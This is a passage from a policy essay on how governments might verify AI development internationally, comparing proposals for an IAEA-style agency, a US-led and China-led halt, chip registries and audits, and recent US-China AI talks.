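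Some managed-access techniques could still be useful:

- **Random selection.** An assessor could choose which research projects to examine from a complete list. If a developer had 200 projects and had misreported AI's role in ten of them, an assessor who checked 20 at random would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The list itself would need checking against computing records, in case the developer had left projects off it.
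- **Testing on site.** The assessor could run tests on the developer's own machines, so the weights would never leave the building. The developer could see the questions, so the assessor would have to replace them regularly.
- **Limited results.** Chemical inspectors can report only whether a listed substance is present. An AI assessor could likewise report only whether capability had grown faster than an agreed rate.
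- **A single inspector.** One person could examine a secret training method and tell colleagues only what they needed to know. That person should be a permanent employee of the assessor who is barred from joining a rival for some time afterwards.

Other inspection techniques would fail at AI companies. A chemical company can log off its computers during an inspection because the inspectors came to look at tanks and pipes, but at an AI company the evidence is on the computers. Looking into a data centre from the doorway reveals almost nothing about the models inside. Monitoring the gates wouldn't help either, since someone can send model weights over a network or carry them out on a pocket-sized drive.

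Managed access also would not prevent individually harmless facts from revealing sensitive information when combined. A developer's headcount, computing power and test scores might each reveal little, but together they could show a rival how efficient the developer's research had become. The assessor would have to consider the figures in combination as well as individually when deciding which to publish.

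The most useful rule to copy is that anyone who withholds information from an inspector must offer other proof. A developer that wanted to keep secret how it divides its computing power, for example, could instead let the assessor check the total against its electricity use and inspect a random sample of the jobs its chips had run.

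## Proposals for an international monitoring body

No treaty gives anyone the right to inspect an AI developer. Researchers have drafted several plans for a body that would have that right, usually borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plans concentrate on computing power because inspectors can count chips and because most of the plans are meant to control large training runs. Governments have so far set up weaker arrangements for sharing test methods and research summaries, without inspections.

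### An agency that checks national regulators

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with national law. Each government would require developers to give notice of frontier training runs and, later, to argue in advance that a run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators must. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive ongoing, anonymised reports on how the chips were used. Companies would answer to their own governments, and an International AI Agency would then harmonise the national systems and monitor whether they worked.

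The agency's influence would come from a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give poorer countries another reason to join.

Belfield finished the paper in September 2024 and expected the agency to grow out of work that had already begun. National institutes would evaluate models together, summits would develop the safeguards, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. Building all this might take years or decades. Four months later, Trump revoked one of the measures the plan built on, the American executive order that required reports on large training runs.

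The chip incentive may have weakened too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also thought the companies were probably many years behind. China might still accept inspections in exchange for much better chips, but threatening to withhold the H200 would achieve little.

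### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing, potentially for decades. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, think this is the only acceptable response to the risk that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. The coalition would use monitoring to enforce the halt.

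The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require its approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. These limits are very low. The cluster of ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass 10^22 operations in about 42 minutes and 10^24 in just under three days. Even 16 of those chips would pass the lower limit in 18 days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have been banned. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

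An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify the other, so neither would have to rely on that body. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The coalition would also restrict research that could make the computing limits useless, and interview researchers to check that they complied. Violators could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

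Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

In *The Closing Window*, their colleague Peter Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose such limits and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates states' refusal to accept inspectors as reversible, but continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He gives the same rating to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. If these ratings are right, delay is a bigger long-term obstacle than distrust between governments.

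The table puts the same four questions to all three papers.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tracked | Advanced chips, large data centres, frontier training runs | AI chips, training above 10^22 operations, some research | The same, plus developments that would defeat the limits |
| Who inspects | National regulators and auditors, whom the agency monitors | A technical body, plus the US and China separately | Each state at home, subject to international checks |
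| Who gets the data | The company's government, then the agency | Mainly the US and China at first | Rival states, so that each can confirm compliance |
| What triggers action | An undeclared run, or a country that fails the safeguards | A banned training run or banned research | Governments deciding that the risk is unacceptable |

Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return has arrived, and so recommends acting early. That uncertainty makes the trigger in the last column hard to use. A government may wait too long for a clear signal, but it will struggle to persuade others if it acts without one. Regular measurements of capability would help, but none of the three plans is designed mainly to produce them.

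### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because a handful of factories make almost all the high-end ones. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique number and entering it in a registry. The next step would be to record every later owner and use random audits to confirm that the chips were where the registry listed them. Security features built into the chips, which might report their location, would come after that.

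Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. It helps that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records. *The Closing Window* adds that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to let foreigners count chips at military sites.

At a known site, inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and compare the total with the electricity bill. An auditor could check whether the chips were in use by sending cryptographic challenges to a random selection of them, a method Belfield takes from a 2023 proposal. A chip busy with something else can't answer in time, so the auditor can tell that it is in use without learning what it is working on.

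Suppose the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips reports that 20,000 are idle, but is secretly training a model on 2,000 of those. An auditor who challenged just 30 of the supposedly idle chips would have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one that was busy. In 90 days, the 2,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek-R1 needed. But the operator could defeat this check by reporting them as serving customers, because the auditor would then expect them to be busy.

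Auditors would need to check what the chips were doing. They might first try to tell training apart from running a finished model, because the two usually make different demands on the hardware. They could also rerun a randomly chosen part of a declared job on chips they trusted and compare the results, or confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it seems |
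|---|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Who should have them | Could begin now, but misses older chips |
| Site inspection and electricity records | How much computing power a known site has | Usable now if the owner admits inspectors |
| Challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is busy | Needs trials in working data centres |
| Checks on declared jobs | Whether chips are doing what the operator says | Still mostly research |
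| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and perhaps how it is used | Limited until suitable chips replace old ones |

The last two methods have to work against a government that is trying to defeat them. *The Closing Window* points out that they could fail even if nobody cheated, because one side might suspect that the other had found a way around them. As a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be convincing, but the owners would lose all the income the chips could earn.

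### Why computing power is not capability

Even if these proposals worked and an inspector knew exactly how many operations went into every model, ranking models by computing power could put them in the wrong order. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Belfield, or five times as many as DeepSeek-R1, which came out 22 months later and was clearly better at mathematics and programming.

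*The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Such a wide range is itself a problem. A model that takes 10^24 operations today, the most that MIRI's draft would permit, would take 10^22 in about four years at the slow rate, or in less than 14 months at the fast rate. It would then fall below the coalition's monitoring threshold. The draft restricts research to slow this decline, but the restrictions would have to work in every country with capable researchers.

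Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, and training compute doesn't measure that improvement. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a cluster of a few. An agency that monitored only the largest sites could therefore track a model's training but miss how people used it afterwards.

Belfield acknowledges that computing power is a proxy, but defends its use because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. This is a good reason to use it as an advance warning. But Belfield also expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, whereas Barnett says it must fall. Their aims differ, since raising the threshold keeps regulation light and lowering it keeps track of the same level of capability. A body monitoring growth would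 do better to use computing records to find training runs that a developer hadn't mentioned, and then test the resulting models.

### The institutions that already exist

The closest thing to Belfield's starting point is an international network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits the work of monitoring capabilities better than the old name, which referred to safety.

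Members of the network have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their scores differ. In the first such exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. An international monitor would need that kind of practice. But the network can't require a developer to provide anything, and a member that receives an unreleased model under a private agreement may not be free to share what it finds.

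More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report reviews published research and explains where experts agree and disagree, so a minister in a country without a testing institute can get a reliable summary. It doesn't collect data from inside companies. Bengio and colleagues conceded in October 2025 that an annual report was too slow for the field, and began publishing shorter updates between editions.

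The United Nations General Assembly also created a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence. The panel gives a voice to many countries that have no frontier developers. It has no inspectors, and the United States voted against appointing its members, so American developers would have little reason to answer if it asked for internal growth figures.

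### Washington and Beijing start talking

China and the United States, which have most of the frontier developers, have their own arrangement. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Officials had already held one dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although some reports treated the next meeting, due by November, as the first.

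The incident channel resembles a hotline. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The White House announcement gave no date for the channel to open. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

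Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports yet, so an American official could learn about an accident from the Chinese government before the company responsible reports it.

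The channel does badly on all four questions as a way of monitoring capability growth. It would carry news of accidents instead of measurements, and only two governments would see it. Nobody has announced a way to check the news, and neither side has said what would follow from it.

The dialogue has more potential. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If the two sides agreed on how to test a model, Chinese and American scores would be easier to compare, even if neither side shared theirs.

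Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI but didn't announce a monitoring scheme.

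Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the separate AI dialogue was set for 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade talks. On 24 November, a column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin (2026) described the dialogue as upcoming and suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In early December there still seemed to be no public report that the meeting had taken place or produced anything. It may have taken place privately, but other countries cannot use the results of an exchange if nothing about it is made public.

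Placing the dialogue within the trade talks helps because senior officials already meet there, but it also exposes the dialogue to every trade dispute. The current truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Could a shared body spread dangerous knowledge?

An international agency would employ people from rival countries, and some of them might pass on what they learned. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though not the best-equipped governments. If companies can't protect their model weights, an agency that kept copies would be another target for theft.

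Proponents reply that the agency needn't hold anything so valuable. The challenges described above reveal only whether a chip is busy. If inspectors had to see more, a developer could use managed access, as chemical plants do. In MIRI's draft, each side also does much of its own checking, so less information passes through a common office, though a foreign government's inspectors may be less welcome than an agency's.

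These replies work well for computing power, but less well for capability tests. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs questions and correct answers, and the full set would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon. Each national institute could keep these tests to itself and send the agency only the results. Other governments would then have to trust the institute, but that is a smaller risk than circulating the answers.

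### Could a state hide a project?

Larger training runs are much harder to hide. With the chips from the earlier examples, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing such a site. A run of 10^24 operations over the same 90 days would need about 320 chips and 450 kilowatts, and could fit inside an ordinary building.

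Belfield's agency would therefore have a much easier job than MIRI's coalition. Both would struggle to detect a large training run that a state spread over many small sites. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for unusual traffic between such sites, but warns that a skilled opponent might disguise it.

Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Relatively few can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city. But this sign is becoming less useful, because a government with AI systems that did most of the research could staff a secret project with far fewer people.

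The harm a hidden project does to others depends on the agreement. Under a halt, an honest country stops while a cheater moves ahead, so inspectors have to be almost certain that nobody is cheating. Under an agreement that only monitors growth, the honest country keeps developing its own models and loses mainly information. Barnett similarly accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit arrangements that require less assurance, such as companies reporting the results of their own safety tests. Critics who say that verification is impossible are usually thinking of a halt.

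### What is possible without trust

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but he thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

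The leaders' public positions support this pessimism. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this won't willingly show its rival how large the lead is.

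MIRI argues that verification is meant for countries that distrust each other. This is right in principle, and nuclear inspections show that it can work. But verification requires rivals to admit inspectors, and neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other into its data centres.

An international monitoring body could start small. Scher and colleagues include a phased version of their proposed agreement, and Belfield describes the path to an agency as incremental. Scientists also began preparing the test-ban monitoring network two decades before the treaty. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, and that effort could pay for early trials.

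The obvious first step would be to exchange test scores for released models, much as the seismologists exchanged earthquake data. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and the American institute has already tested DeepSeek's. The exchange would be uneven at first, because the leading American models are closed and Chinese testers would need an ordinary account or a special arrangement to access them.

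A harder step would be for each government to report one figure every quarter, such as the time horizon of the best model any of its developers was using internally. Nobody could verify the figure immediately, but later releases would provide a rough check. If a country reported 16 hours in January and one of its companies released a model with a horizon of 64 hours in April, far above the recent trend, other governments would have good reason to ask what had happened. A country could still lie about a model it never meant to release.

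Sharing figures first is a poor strategy if Barnett is right that the opportunity for stronger controls is disappearing. Talks about test scores could last for years while chips spread and training gets cheaper. Governments can guard against some of this by starting the chip registry now, which doesn't need a treaty. The registry is more urgent than testing, which will still be possible next year, because chips sold without a record this year may never be found.
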